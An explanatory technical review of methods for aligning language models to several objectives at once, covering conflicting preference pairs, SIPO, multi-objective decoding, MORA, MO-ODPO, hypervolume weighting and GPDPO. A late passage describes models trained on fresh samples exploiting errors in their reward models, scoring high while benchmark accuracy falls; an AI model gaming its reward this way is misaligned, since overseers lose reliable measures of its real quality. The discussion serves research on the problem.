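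The number of labels may be more important. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies groups of users with different preferences, a problem much like that of several objectives. It constructs a loss that leads to the right model given enough data, but this loss learns only from pairs on which every group agrees. It also proves that using the other pairs means giving up either that guarantee or direct training on the labels. One alternative is to train a reward model for each group and relabel the pairs using the average of the models' scores. By analogy, discarding conflicting pairs may do little harm with tens of thousands of labeled pairs but be harmful with 300 labels per round.

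Excluding conflicting pairs would have a greater downside in practice than in the exclusion experiment, because annotators have to label a pair under every objective to find out whether the labels agree. With 300 labels and two objectives, they could check 150 pairs, and at the BeaverTails conflict rate of 53.83%, only about 69 would remain. In the experiment, the version without conflicts received 300 labels on agreeing pairs, apparently without counting the labels used on rejected pairs.

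### An experiment to decide between the explanations

A decisive experiment would start from OGC-DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels are informative, and train models with and without conflicting pairs. It would then repeat the comparison while making four changes, one at a time, to bring the setup closer to the filtering studies: reusing the first round's responses throughout, labeling every chosen pair under both objectives, replacing clipped CAGrad with loss weighting, and raising the budget from 1,800 labels to 20,000. If leaving out conflicting pairs began to help after one of these changes, that change would explain the disagreement. The experiment should also combine the changes, because opposite labels on one pair may do more harm under loss weighting than under clipped CAGrad.

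Each comparison would need several training runs, several preference weights and a judge that had not supplied the labels. It would also need a control that removes agreeing pairs with the same residuals and novelty as the conflicting ones. If removing those pairs lowered the scores as much as removing the conflicting pairs, the benefit would come from labels that rank high on those two measures, whether or not the objectives conflict.

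## Generating responses that beat both originals

Another option is to keep the prompt of a conflicting pair and find a better response to it. In SIPO, short for Self-Improvement DPO framework towards Pareto Optimality, Li and colleagues look for a dominating response, one that scores higher than both originals on every objective. In the drain example, it would have to be more helpful than the detailed answer and more harmless than the cautious one. Training the model to prefer this response to either original creates no conflict, because the labels for both objectives agree.

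Paying people to write thousands of such responses would cost too much, so the models in training write, review and score the responses themselves. The method has five stages:

1. Train one DPO model per objective on the original labels.
2. Use a mixture of these models to write several responses to each prompt that has a conflicting pair.
3. Have a model review each response, then rewrite the response to follow the review.
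4. Keep a response only if the models score it above both originals on every objective.
5. Train each objective's model further, with the new response as the winner and each original as a loser.

### Mixing models as they write

The second stage uses multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* to handle any preference weights without retraining. MOD leaves the specialists' parameters unchanged and combines their predictions for each next token, whereas DPO soups averages the parameters.

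The rule follows from the formula for the ideal model. A specialist that is optimal for reward rᵢ gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiplying the results gives

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ ∝ π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

The right-hand side is the ideal model for the weighted reward. The margin between any two responses is therefore exactly the weighted average of the specialists' margins. DPO soups has this property only if margins are linear in the parameters.

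Turning these products into probabilities would require a sum over every possible response. Shi and colleagues avoid the sum by seeking only the response with the highest product. They prove that, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, this one has the highest probability under the reference model. Searching every response is also impossible, so in practice MOD builds an answer one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest product at each step. This is the same as multiplying each model's logits (its raw scores for each token) by its preference weight, adding them up, and choosing the token with the highest total.

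Suppose an answer to the drain question begins "You can clear it by", and the two specialists give these invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Plain average | MOD product, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixing | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| pouring | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| calling | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

MOD picks "pouring", which could lead to a safe method with hot water, although neither specialist ranks it first. A plain average would pick "calling". Multiplication penalises any word to which one specialist assigns a very low probability, so MOD tends to pick words that are reasonably likely under both. MOD would pick "mixing" only if the weight on helpfulness were above about 0.81.

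Shi and colleagues tested MOD on BeaverTails with DPO specialists trained from Alpaca-7B. It generally had a better Pareto front than averaging the specialists' parameters, and was slightly behind MODPO, which needs a new training run for each weighting of the objectives. In another experiment, with reinforcement learning specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than parameter averaging's when the objectives were weighted equally. MOD's disadvantage is that it has to run every specialist for every token. Shi and colleagues limit the memory this takes by storing each specialist as a small set of parameters added to a shared model.

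### One prompt through SIPO

For the drain question, the first stage trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both from the same supervised fine-tuned model. MOD then generates an answer at each of several preference weights. The HelpSteer instructions in zyttt-coder's *SIPO*, the paper's code repository, use weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Always taking the top token yields only one answer per weight, so getting different answers requires changing the weights.

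Next, a model receives the question and one of the answers and writes three suggestions for making the answer safer and more helpful. For the drain question, the suggestions might be to leave out the toxic mixture, add a safe method and mention when to call a plumber. Li and colleagues intended a mixture of specialists to write the suggestions, but found that the specialists wrote similar ones, so they used only the harmlessness specialist for BeaverTails and only the correctness specialist for HelpSteer. The mixture that wrote the answer then rewrites it to follow the suggestions.

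The method uses no new human labels at this stage, but its prompts provide some outside guidance through worked examples of good reviews and rewrites. The BeaverTails review prompt also briefly describes what makes an answer safe and helpful.

Suppose that the original answers score 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and 2 and 6, as in the earlier table of invented scores. The new answers might score as follows, with helpfulness first:

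| Weight on helpfulness | Sampled answer | Rewritten answer | Rewrite beats both originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (4, 7) | (5, 7) | no |
| 0.4 | (5.5, 6.5) | (6.5, 6.5) | yes |
| 0.6 | (6.5, 5) | (7, 7) | yes |
| 0.8 | (7, 3) | (7.5, 3.5) | no |

No sampled answer scores above 6 on both objectives, but two rewrites do. When several responses pass, Li and colleagues keep the one with the highest average reward, here the answer at (7, 7). The last stage trains on two pairs, each with this answer as the winner and a different original as the loser.

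Real rewrites can be much less thorough. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The sampled answer recommends family support, contraception and financial incentives to delay having children. The review advises against suggesting restrictions on reproductive choices. The rewrite adds an opening sentence defending people's right to make those choices but leaves the rest almost unchanged, including the description of family support as a way "to prevent people on welfare from having kids". Li and colleagues consider the rewrite less harmful and about as helpful.

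### What the filter accepts

If the two original responses in a conflicting pair score (3, 1) and (1, 3), a new response must score above 3 on both objectives to beat both originals on each.

| New response | Beats both originals on both objectives | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.2) | yes | 3.35 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | no | 2.50 |
| (5, 2.9) | no | 3.95 |

At equal weights, each original scores 2 and all three new responses score higher. The response at (2.5, 2.5) fails the strict rule because it loses to the first original on the first objective, although it beats that original on the second. Neither original dominates it, and it would be a better choice than either for anyone whose weight on the first objective is between 0.25 and 0.75. The response at (5, 2.9) has the highest weighted score but fails by a small amount on one objective. The strict rule discards good compromises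 because they would still conflict with at least one original.

The actual filter accepts a new response only if six models all rate it as better. Two are the specialists, and the other four are weighted averages of the specialists' parameters, with weights from 0.2 to 0.8. If averaging the parameters exactly averaged the implicit rewards, these four would reject no further responses, because a response that wins under both specialists also wins under any weighted average of their rewards. They can reject more only because the implicit rewards aren't exactly linear in the parameters.

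Li and colleagues ran these stages on 2,500 conflicting pairs from BeaverTails and obtained 2,102 dominating responses (84%). On HelpSteer, they obtained 369 from 582 conflicting pairs (63%). The 2,500 pairs are probably about half of the conflicting pairs available in BeaverTails, since a conflict rate of 53.83% would produce about 4,800 in a training set of 9,000.

The high yields are weak evidence of quality, because the method gives each prompt several chances to pass. If the scores were pure noise and the two objectives were unrelated, a single candidate would beat both originals on a given objective a third of the time, and on both objectives a ninth of the time. With eight independent candidates (four samples and four rewrites), at least one would pass for about 46% of pairs. The reported yields are higher than that, but a filter with noisy scores would still accept many responses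 that are no better than the originals.

### Models that score their own text

The rewards in the filter are the implicit rewards of the DPO models, so SIPO needs no separate reward models. Li and colleagues print the reward for objective i as

r̂ᵢ(x, y) = β log πᵢ(y|x) + β log Z(x)

This formula leaves out the reference model's probability, which, unlike Z(x), doesn't cancel when the filter compares two responses.

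A filter that followed the printed formula would mostly compare how probable the texts are, and longer texts are less probable. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-probability of −69, while one of 200 such tokens has −139. With a beta of 0.1, the longer answer would score about 7 points lower, regardless of quality. The printed formula would also favour the new responses over the originals, because MOD builds them from tokens to which the same specialists assign high probability.

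zyttt-coder's commands for the filter load both the supervised fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference, and the weights added in DPO training. This is consistent with the correct formula but doesn't confirm it, because the added weights can't run without the underlying model anyway. On HelpSteer, the selected responses were more verbose than the originals, which would be surprising if the filter had penalised length so heavily. The omission may therefore exist only in the paper, although MOD's unusually probable tokens could also have offset the penalty.

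Even the correct formula may favour a model's own text. When a model samples its own responses, their average log-ratio to the reference model equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which is never negative, whereas the average for the original responses can be. This bias is probably weaker in SIPO because its candidates come from a mixture of models, but the specialists still score text they helped generate.

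Li and colleagues checked the selected responses with separate reward models. On HelpSteer, the responses scored higher on average than the better original on both correctness (by 6.03%) and verbosity (by 27.44%). On BeaverTails, they scored much higher on harmlessness (by 96.83%) but lower on helpfulness (by 11.75%). The percentages mean little, because adding a constant to every reward would change them. The helpfulness difference is about 0.4 points on the reward model's scale.

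According to the outside reward model, at least some of the BeaverTails responses did not dominate their originals. If every response had been more helpful than the more helpful original, their average helpfulness could not have been lower. The filter had accepted each of them as more helpful, so the helpfulness specialist then trained on some preferences with the wrong winner.

### What keeps the specialists apart

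For the last stage, Li and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss. With y_c as the new response, y_l as one of the originals and πᵢ as the objective's model from the first stage, the intended loss is

Loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / πᵢ(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / πᵢ(y_l|x)] ) − α · log π(y_c|x) / |y_c|

The second term rewards the model for making the new response more likely per token. Here |y_c| is the response's length and α is 0.1. Li and colleagues added the term to prevent forgetting. It also discourages the model from lowering the DPO loss by making all the responses less likely.

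The paper's version of the loss multiplies the margin by the original label pᵢ, which is −1 for one of the two objectives on every conflicting pair. As written, it would train that objective's model to prefer the originals to the new response. The label is presumably left over from the first stage's loss, since the new response is clearly meant to be the winner in the text.

With the label gone, both specialists appear to train on the same pairs. If they became the same model, changing the preference weights would have no effect. One safeguard is that each specialist continues from its own first-stage model and uses that model as its reference, so the last stage adds to what the specialist has already learned. Suppose the helpfulness specialist has a margin of +3 for the detailed drain answer over the cautious one, and the harmlessness specialist has −3. The new pairs push both original answers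 down equally at first, so neither margin changes much.

The learning rates also limit the change. For HelpSteer, the rate in the last stage is a hundredth of the rate in the first. For BeaverTails, it is a hundredth for the helpfulness specialist and a tenth for the harmlessness specialist. zyttt-coder's training command takes the objective's original dataset as input alongside the new responses, so labels specific to that objective may still play some part, although the command doesn't show how.

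Even so, the range of trade-offs should shrink. Suppose the helpfulness specialist gives the detailed answer an implicit reward of +1.5 and the cautious answer −1.5, the harmlessness specialist gives the reverse, and both give the new answer +0.5. Leaving aside differences in the reference model, MOD would rank the detailed answer above the new one at helpfulness weights above 0.67. If the last stage raises the new answer's reward by 0.25 in both specialists and lowers the original answers' rewards by 0.25, that threshold rises to 0.83. If the changes are 1 point each, MOD would rank the new answer first at every weight. This helps users who want the new answer, but users who care almost entirely about one objective lose some control.

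### Results against other methods

Li and colleagues compared SIPO with MODPO, DPO soups, loss weighting and MOD, using a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and preference weights from 0 to 1. They report that SIPO's Pareto front was well ahead of the other four on both BeaverTails and HelpSteer. MOD came second, ahead of the methods that train with DPO alone, and MODPO was generally better than DPO soups and loss weighting.

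MOD is the most informative baseline because SIPO's trained specialists also generate their test answers with MOD, so the difference between the two comes from the extra training. Any gains over loss weighting and DPO soups also include the benefit of MOD itself. On BeaverTails, Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. They do not name the baseline, but it may be MOD, since they separately plot SIPO's average improvement over MOD across the preference weights.

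MOD's lead over MODPO may not hold in general. Shi and colleagues found MODPO slightly ahead on the same dataset when the starting model was Alpaca-7B.

The gains of 2.1 and 3.0 points exceed the roughly one-point difference that chance could plausibly produce between two MODPO models on these scales. However, averaging over several preference weights would reduce the uncertainty less than it may seem, because MOD uses the same two specialists at every weight, so one unusually good training run could raise the whole front. Repeating the training would show how often that happens.

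Li and colleagues describe the improvement on BeaverTails as mostly in helpfulness, although the average gain was 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two reward models use different scales, and an average can hide a gain concentrated at a few preference weights.

Helpfulness improved even though the new responses were less helpful than the more helpful originals. To be useful for training, the new responses need only be better than what the model would otherwise write. The more helpful originals were probably a high standard, since annotators chose them for helpfulness alone, whatever their risks. A model that balances two objectives would usually write less helpful answers than those originals, so it could still learn from the new responses.

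SIPO improved on MOD by more on BeaverTails than on HelpSteer. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because BeaverTails has a larger proportion of conflicts, but the HelpSteer data they appear to have used had a larger proportion still. The dataset names in zyttt-coder's HelpSteer commands end in "0.6", which supports the earlier inference that the 970 training pairs were a subset with 60% conflicts, compared with 53.83% in BeaverTails. HelpSteer also supplied less than a fifth as many new responses, and its reward model has a different scale, so the sizes of the two improvements are hard to compare.

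SIPO also helped without MOD at test time, since averaging the parameters of its specialists gave a much better Pareto front than ordinary DPO soups on both datasets. Li and colleagues also tested Alpaca-7B on BeaverTails, but left out the review and rewriting stages because their prompts exceeded the model's 512-token limit. The shortened method still beat all the baselines.

### Which parts of SIPO matter

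Removing the review and rewriting stages from the main experiments worsened the Pareto front on both datasets. The effect may have been larger on HelpSteer because verbosity is easy to increase by rewriting. In their HelpSteer prompt, Li and colleagues ask for suggestions that would make a response "more correct and verbose", and the rewrite in their example is much longer than the original.

Removing the filter did more damage. Li and colleagues trained on the same number of rewritten responses as before, but chose them at random. On HelpSteer, the results at some preference weights were worse than those of MOD without further training. Self-generated text alone is therefore not enough, and the models' own scores must contain some useful information despite their faults.

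The test can't show whether dominance matters, though. The filter removes responses that fail to beat both originals, then picks the one with the highest average reward from those that remain. Random selection removes both rules. A better control would choose the response with the highest average reward without requiring it to beat both originals. In the experiments with Reward Consistency Sampling, a similar control accounted for most of the improvement over the original data.

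Li and colleagues also compared ways to pair the new response with the originals. The table lists these pairings for one specialist, so the preferred original is the one that won on that specialist's objective.

| Preferences in the last stage | Result |
|---|---|
| New response over both originals (SIPO) | best on HelpSteer, joint best on BeaverTails |
| New response over the preferred original | similar on BeaverTails, worse on HelpSteer |
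| New response over the preferred original, and that original over the rejected one | worse than SIPO |
| Preferred original over the rejected one | worst, and below MOD on HelpSteer |

The last row is a control showing that more training on the old labels doesn't produce the gains. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to the return of conflicting preferences. Each specialist is still trained only on its own objective's labels, so any conflict arises when MOD combines the specialists. The specialists could also have overfit, because they had already trained on the old labels for several epochs before this extra round.

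The second row keeps the specialists more distinct, because each trains against a different original. But it lowers the probability of only the original that the specialist should prefer, which shrinks that original's margin over the rejected one. A helpfulness specialist could learn to prefer the new drain answer to the detailed one while losing some of its preference for the detailed answer over the cautious one. Li and colleagues suggest that this forgetting explains the worse result on HelpSteer. Using both originals as losers largely avoids it.

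Li and colleagues also replaced the conflicting pairs with agreeing ones. SIPO then brought no improvement and was sometimes worse than MOD without further training. They take this as confirmation that SIPO works by resolving conflicts. The result counts against the simpler explanation that any training on a model's own best responses would help. But the experiments with different conflict rates suggest that specialists trained on agreeing pairs should already be good at both objectives, so there may have been less to gain. Testing SIPO on agreeing and conflicting prompts with the same starting specialists would separate these explanations.

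### When no response can beat both

The main experiments cover two objectives, models with 7 billion parameters and a single round of new responses. Reward models provide all the scores. They are different from the models that filtered the responses, so SIPO can't have gained simply by selecting text that the final reward models scored highly. Human judges might still disagree with the scores, especially for verbosity, where a model can raise its score by adding unnecessary detail.

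Adding objectives makes dominating responses much harder to find. If new responses were no better than the originals on average and five objectives were unrelated, a candidate would beat both originals on all five only once in 243 attempts. With eight candidates per pair, at most 3.3% of pairs would yield such a response. Correlated objectives and better candidates would raise the yield, but a response would still have to pass the filter on every objective.

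For some prompts, no dominating response exists. If one objective is verbosity and the other is conciseness, a response would have to be longer than the longer original and shorter than the shorter one. Li and colleagues chose correctness and verbosity, which are much easier to satisfy together because a response can often be lengthened with accurate detail.

Some safety prompts, such as the drain question, have safe answers that are also useful. But in BeaverTails, even instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful. If one original gives complete instructions and the other refuses, a response more helpful than both would need instructions at least as good, so it could not be more harmless than the refusal. A refusal that offers help with addiction may be the best answer, but it wouldn't pass a filter that measured helpfulness this way.

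The filter rejected every candidate for 398 of the BeaverTails pairs and 213 of the HelpSteer pairs. Li and colleagues' results can't show whether these prompts have no dominating response or whether the models failed to write one. Some accepted responses may not dominate the originals either, because the filter may have overrated them. On BeaverTails, the new responses were more harmless but less helpful, as safe answers would be if no dominating response existed.

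If both originals are already Pareto-optimal, no new response can resolve their conflict, and this should happen more often as the starting responses improve. SIPO should therefore help most when the originals are mediocre, as many of Alpaca-7B's answers in BeaverTails are. A second round that started from the first round's responses would have to improve on better originals. Li and colleagues raise this concern about repeated rounds, and also note that the models' sampling biases could build up.

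For pairs without a dominating response, Li and colleagues raise the possibility of generating two new responses instead of one. The first would beat the more helpful original on helpfulness, and the second would beat the more harmless original on harmlessness. Such responses should be easier to find, though they expect them to improve the front less. No pair of texts would carry opposite labels, but the specialists could still learn opposite habits. For the methamphetamine request, one would learn to write better instructions and the other to write a better refusal.

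## Rewriting prompts and sampling during training

SIPO searches only once for better responses to the same prompts. When no response to a prompt can satisfy both objectives, developers can rewrite the prompt instead. They can also have the model generate new responses throughout training, so it keeps learning from the kind of answers it currently gives.

### Do prompts limit rewards?

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that objectives conflict because each prompt limits the combinations of rewards that any response can reach. This is true of some prompts, such as the request for methamphetamine instructions, but the limit also depends on how developers define helpfulness. For example, Huang and colleagues tell their helpfulness judge to ignore whether an answer is illegal or dangerous, so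 a refusal can hardly score well.

To test the claim, they sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. On safety prompts, over 30% of the responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and larger samples didn't improve the distribution of scores. That is weak evidence of a limit, because drawing more responses from the same model should improve only the best response and leave the distribution about the same. A better test would track the most helpful safe response to each prompt.

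Their training results are more relevant. When they trained models on preference pairs chosen from 16, 32 or 64 responses, the harmlessness and helpfulness rates averaged 77.0%, 76.4% and 76.9%, respectively. Sampling more than 16 responses therefore didn't help.

### Merging two requests

Huang and colleagues' method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), combines a risky request with an ordinary one, so that a response can refuse the first and still be helpful on the second. It works as follows:

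1. The model answers each safety prompt several times, and a judge scores the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Prompts with an average below 3.5 go on to the next step.
2. A language model merges each of these prompts with a randomly chosen ordinary question, in four different versions.
3. The model in training writes eight responses to each version. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, marks each response safe or unsafe, and a separate reward model scores its quality.
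4. Versions with only safe or only unsafe responses are dropped. Of the rest, the version with the largest gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe response is kept.
5. Those two responses form a preference pair for DPO, with the safe one as the winner.

In one example, a user wants a legally parked car towed because it takes up a convenient spot. The ordinary question is which distortions cognitive behavioural therapy covers in its thought-restructuring exercises. In one merged version, the user complains about the car, asks how to get it towed illegally, and then moves on to the therapy question with "Anyway". A good response would refuse to help with the towing and explain the distortions.

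The test in the first step finds prompts on which the model is usually unhelpful, but these prompts don't necessarily have a low limit. The drain question could fail the test if the model always recommended a plumber, even though a safe and useful answer exists. If the question were merged with one about cleaning a kettle, the model could score well by recommending a plumber for the drain and answering the kettle question in full. It would learn to treat the two requests differently, but not how to clear a drain safely.

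### Results on ordinary prompts

Huang and colleagues replaced the safety data with 5,856 merged prompts. The table shows their results for a Llama-3 model trained on one objective after the other, with UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, harmlessness first | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| MORA, harmlessness first | 99.26% | 73.23% |
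| DPO, helpfulness first | 75.07% | 62.36% |
| MORA, helpfulness first | 99.79% | 64.38% |

With harmlessness first, Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) and OrthAlign reached similar helpfulness but only 84% and 88% harmless answers.

The lead is much smaller when the model learns both objectives together. MORA reached 96.54% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%, compared with 96.34% and 77.01% for RCS in an earlier study with the same baseline results. Huang and colleagues leave RCS out of their comparison for this setting. They give MORA's average as 86.67%, but its two rates average 87.84%. The lower figure matches the RCS average, so it may be a copying error.

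The tests used single requests, so the benefits carry over from merged prompts to ordinary ones. AdvBench supplied direct requests for harmful content, and AlpacaEval supplied ordinary instructions. But the researchers didn't measure how helpful the model was on the original safety prompts, and a model could refuse every one of those and still do well on both tests. In one published example, the trained model refuses to explain how to make a bomb and offers help with safe chemistry experiments, but we can't tell from one example how it handles borderline requests like the drain question.

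The gain in harmlessness may also not require merging prompts. In the earlier sampling experiments, models trained on both objectives together with unmerged prompts gave over 99% harmless answers. Llama-Guard-3 selected the safe and unsafe responses in those experiments too, and it judged the final tests, so some of the gain may reflect its particular standards.

The merged prompts probably contributed more to helpfulness. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness first and then for safety, with up to 5,000 merged prompts added to the safety data. The helpfulness win rate rose steadily to as much as 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%. Ordinary questions mixed into the safety data might have had the same effect by keeping the model from forgetting how to answer them. Training on the same risky and ordinary requests as separate prompts would show whether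 merging matters.

### Multi-Objective Online DPO

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, keep the original requests but add the preference weights to the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Draw a random set of preference weights, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Put them in front of the user's request, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
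3. Have the current model write two responses.
4. Score both with a reward model for each objective. The reward models see only the original request.
5. Label the response with the higher weighted score as the winner, and update the model with the DPO loss.

Suppose the model writes the two original drain answers. The detailed answer scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and the cautious answer scores 2 and 6. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the detailed answer wins by 5.2 to 2.8. With the weights swapped, the cautious answer wins by the same scores. The labels are still opposite, but they no longer cancel out because they belong to prompts that state different weights. One model can learn both preferences, and users can choose a trade-off by changing the weights in the prompt.

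MO-ODPO also accounts for the size of each reward gap before it assigns a label. If the detailed answer leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 4 on harmlessness, the cautious answer wins at equal weights, whereas loss weighting would give the pair two opposite labels. MO-ODPO still loses some information, because a narrow win and a clear win produce the same label.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, on Anthropic-HH and on Reddit summaries. Its Pareto front dominated those of all the baselines except ODPO soups, which averages the parameters of specialists trained with online DPO. ODPO soups scored highest on single objectives, but its trade-offs between objectives were worse. A separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those from other methods. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher, so its advantage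 isn't limited to scores from the reward models it trained on.

The weights need to be drawn carefully. On Anthropic-HH, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights made the responses cluster around a single trade-off. *Which Preferences to Train On?* likewise found that mostly balanced weights worked for helpfulness and harmlessness but collapsed the Pareto front for helpfulness and humour.

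That paper's method, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. During training, it samples more often the weights for which the current model gets the lowest weighted reward. It had the best Pareto front on most tasks and took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights. But a low reward may also mean that a trade-off is inherently difficult, in which case extra training on it would help little.

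### Measuring a front by its hypervolume

Other methods reward progress on several objectives directly. One measure of progress is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of points dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area.

Suppose three models score (2, 6), (4, 5) and (6, 2), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each model covers a rectangle between the reference point and its own scores. The rectangles overlap, so their combined area can be added up in vertical strips:

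2 × 6 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 26

The hypervolume contribution of a new model is the area it adds:

| New model | New hypervolume | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 26 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | 28 | 2 |
| (8, 1) | 28 | 2 |
| (5, 6) | 32 | 6 |

The model at (3, 4) adds nothing because the one at (4, 5) dominates it. The contributions depend on the reference point. If it were (0, −2), the model at (8, 1) would contribute 6 instead of 2, while the one at (5, 4) would still contribute 2. Changing the scale of one objective can also change the points' relative contributions.

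In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) tested volume as a training target for finding style-transfer and translation prompts. Two methods that maximised volume balanced three rewards better than one that looked for an update direction improving all three.

### Hypervolume-guided weighting

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use hypervolume to reward checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. After every training step, they score the current checkpoint on validation questions and compare it with the best earlier ones. They then multiply every reward in the next step by

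0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(hypervolume contribution)

The multiplier is 0.5 if the checkpoint doesn't extend the front, 0.65 if it adds 0.1 and 1.64 if it adds 1. It can't exceed 2. The preference weights stay fixed.

The multiplier is the same for every response, so it doesn't change which responses score higher. It mainly makes the next update larger or smaller. Even that effect may disappear with GRPO, one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms in the study. GRPO compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt and normally divides the differences by their spread, which cancels any common multiplier.

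The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They tested three sets of weights with each of the three algorithms. Hypervolume-guided weighting improved all three average scores in four of the nine comparisons and gave mixed results in the other five. In one of the four, which used GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and the average response shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. If the multiplier did cancel, that improvement must have been due to chance.

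The method also did little to speed up training. It reached its front 2.5 steps sooner than fixed weights with GRPO, but 1.7 and 1.4 steps later with the other two algorithms. With equal weights, the multiplier was higher on average, and Lu and colleagues suggest the resulting updates were too aggressive.

Their second method uses the objectives' gradients to change their weights. It quickly reduced the weight on brevity, which the model learned easily, and put more on accuracy. It reached its Pareto front about six steps sooner on average than training with fixed weights did.

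### Dominance within a group of responses

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for Pareto dominance between individual responses. Its method, Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization, builds on GD²PO, a version of GRPO that drops any response scoring above the group average on one objective and below it on another.

Suppose four responses to a prompt score (6, 2), (5, 1), (3, 7) and (2, 6) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average is 4 on both objectives, so GD²PO would drop all four. But the first response dominates the second, and the third dominates the fourth. GPDPO turns these relations into two preference pairs and adds a DPO-like loss for them to the usual training. It uses only pairs with at least one dropped response, and it needs no extra responses or scores.

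In GPDPO, a winning response doesn't have to extend a Pareto front. GPDPO would reward the response at (6, 2) for beating the one at (5, 1), even if the model had often written better answers. RCS has the same limitation.

Xu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to call software tools. They rewarded correctness and longer reasoning, up to 512 words, and some runs added a third reward for correct formatting. With two rewards, about 88% of the dropped responses dominated or were dominated by another response in their group. GPDPO had the highest accuracy in all four combinations of model and rewards, beating the next best method by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. That lead is only 3 to 15 questions on the 597-question test, and each result comes from one training run.

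One comparison tests the dominance rule itself, which the SIPO experiments did not do. Choosing winners by total reward instead lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 64.99% to 61.81%, slightly below the 62.48% for GD²PO. Pairs in which one objective gains at the expense of another may therefore do more harm than good in this setting, but confirming this would require repeated runs.

### What each method needs

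| Method | Scoring | New responses | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORA | helpfulness judge, safety classifier and reward model | 32 for each merged pair of requests, plus those for the first test | one for each trade-off |
| MO-ODPO | a reward model for each objective | 2 per prompt on each pass through the data | one for all trade-offs |
| Hypervolume-guided weighting | a reward for each objective, plus a validation test after every step | a group per prompt at each step | one for each set of weights |
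| GPDPO | a reward for each objective | 4 per prompt at each step | one for each set of weights |

MORA creates all its data before DPO training begins, so developers can inspect and reuse it. The other methods generate and score responses as they train. A 200-step GPDPO run with 512 prompts per step uses about 410,000 responses. For developers who want many trade-offs, MO-ODPO uses the fewest resources of the four methods, because they need to train and store only one model.

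### Errors in the judge over repeated rounds

Sampling fresh responses during training can let a model repeatedly exploit mistakes in its reward models, moving further towards any style they overrate. If the dataset is fixed, the reward models can misjudge only the responses in it.

Choosing the best of many responses makes the problem worse. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two responses is overrated by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of eight by 1.42. MO-ODPO compares only two responses at a time, but it does so repeatedly with the same reward models, so a consistent bias can build up.

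This happened in experiments by Oh and colleagues, where a weak reward model gave some models high scores even as their benchmark accuracy fell. Gupta and colleagues report no significant exploitation of this kind with the penalty they chose for moving away from the starting model. Their outside judge's results support this, but the judge compared the methods' outputs and did not track one model's quality from round to round.

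### Diversity and trade-offs over repeated rounds

Fresh sampling also depends on the responses being diverse. If both responses to a prompt are nearly identical, small errors in the reward models can determine which one is preferred, and the model learns little from the label. Repeated training can make responses this similar by concentrating probability on a few answers.

The available measurements don't show a general loss of diversity. MO-ODPO's front on the Reddit summaries was narrow after one pass through the data and became much wider with further training, up to three passes. The model had learned to respond more to the weights in the prompt, though its answers at any one setting could still have become more alike. Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's next token is. In the last 50 of 200 steps, it was slightly higher for a GPDPO model (0.080) than for models trained with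 GRPO (0.075) or GD²PO (0.072).

Conflicts between rewards also became rarer during GPDPO training. Xu, Chen and colleagues credit the dominance pairs, but two of the three rewards were also near their maximums. Over the last 50 steps, the average reward was 0.99 out of 1 for length and 0.96 out of 1 for formatting, so most responses must have been nearly tied on both, which makes conflicts less likely. Correctness could still improve, averaging 1.63 on a scale from −3 to 3.

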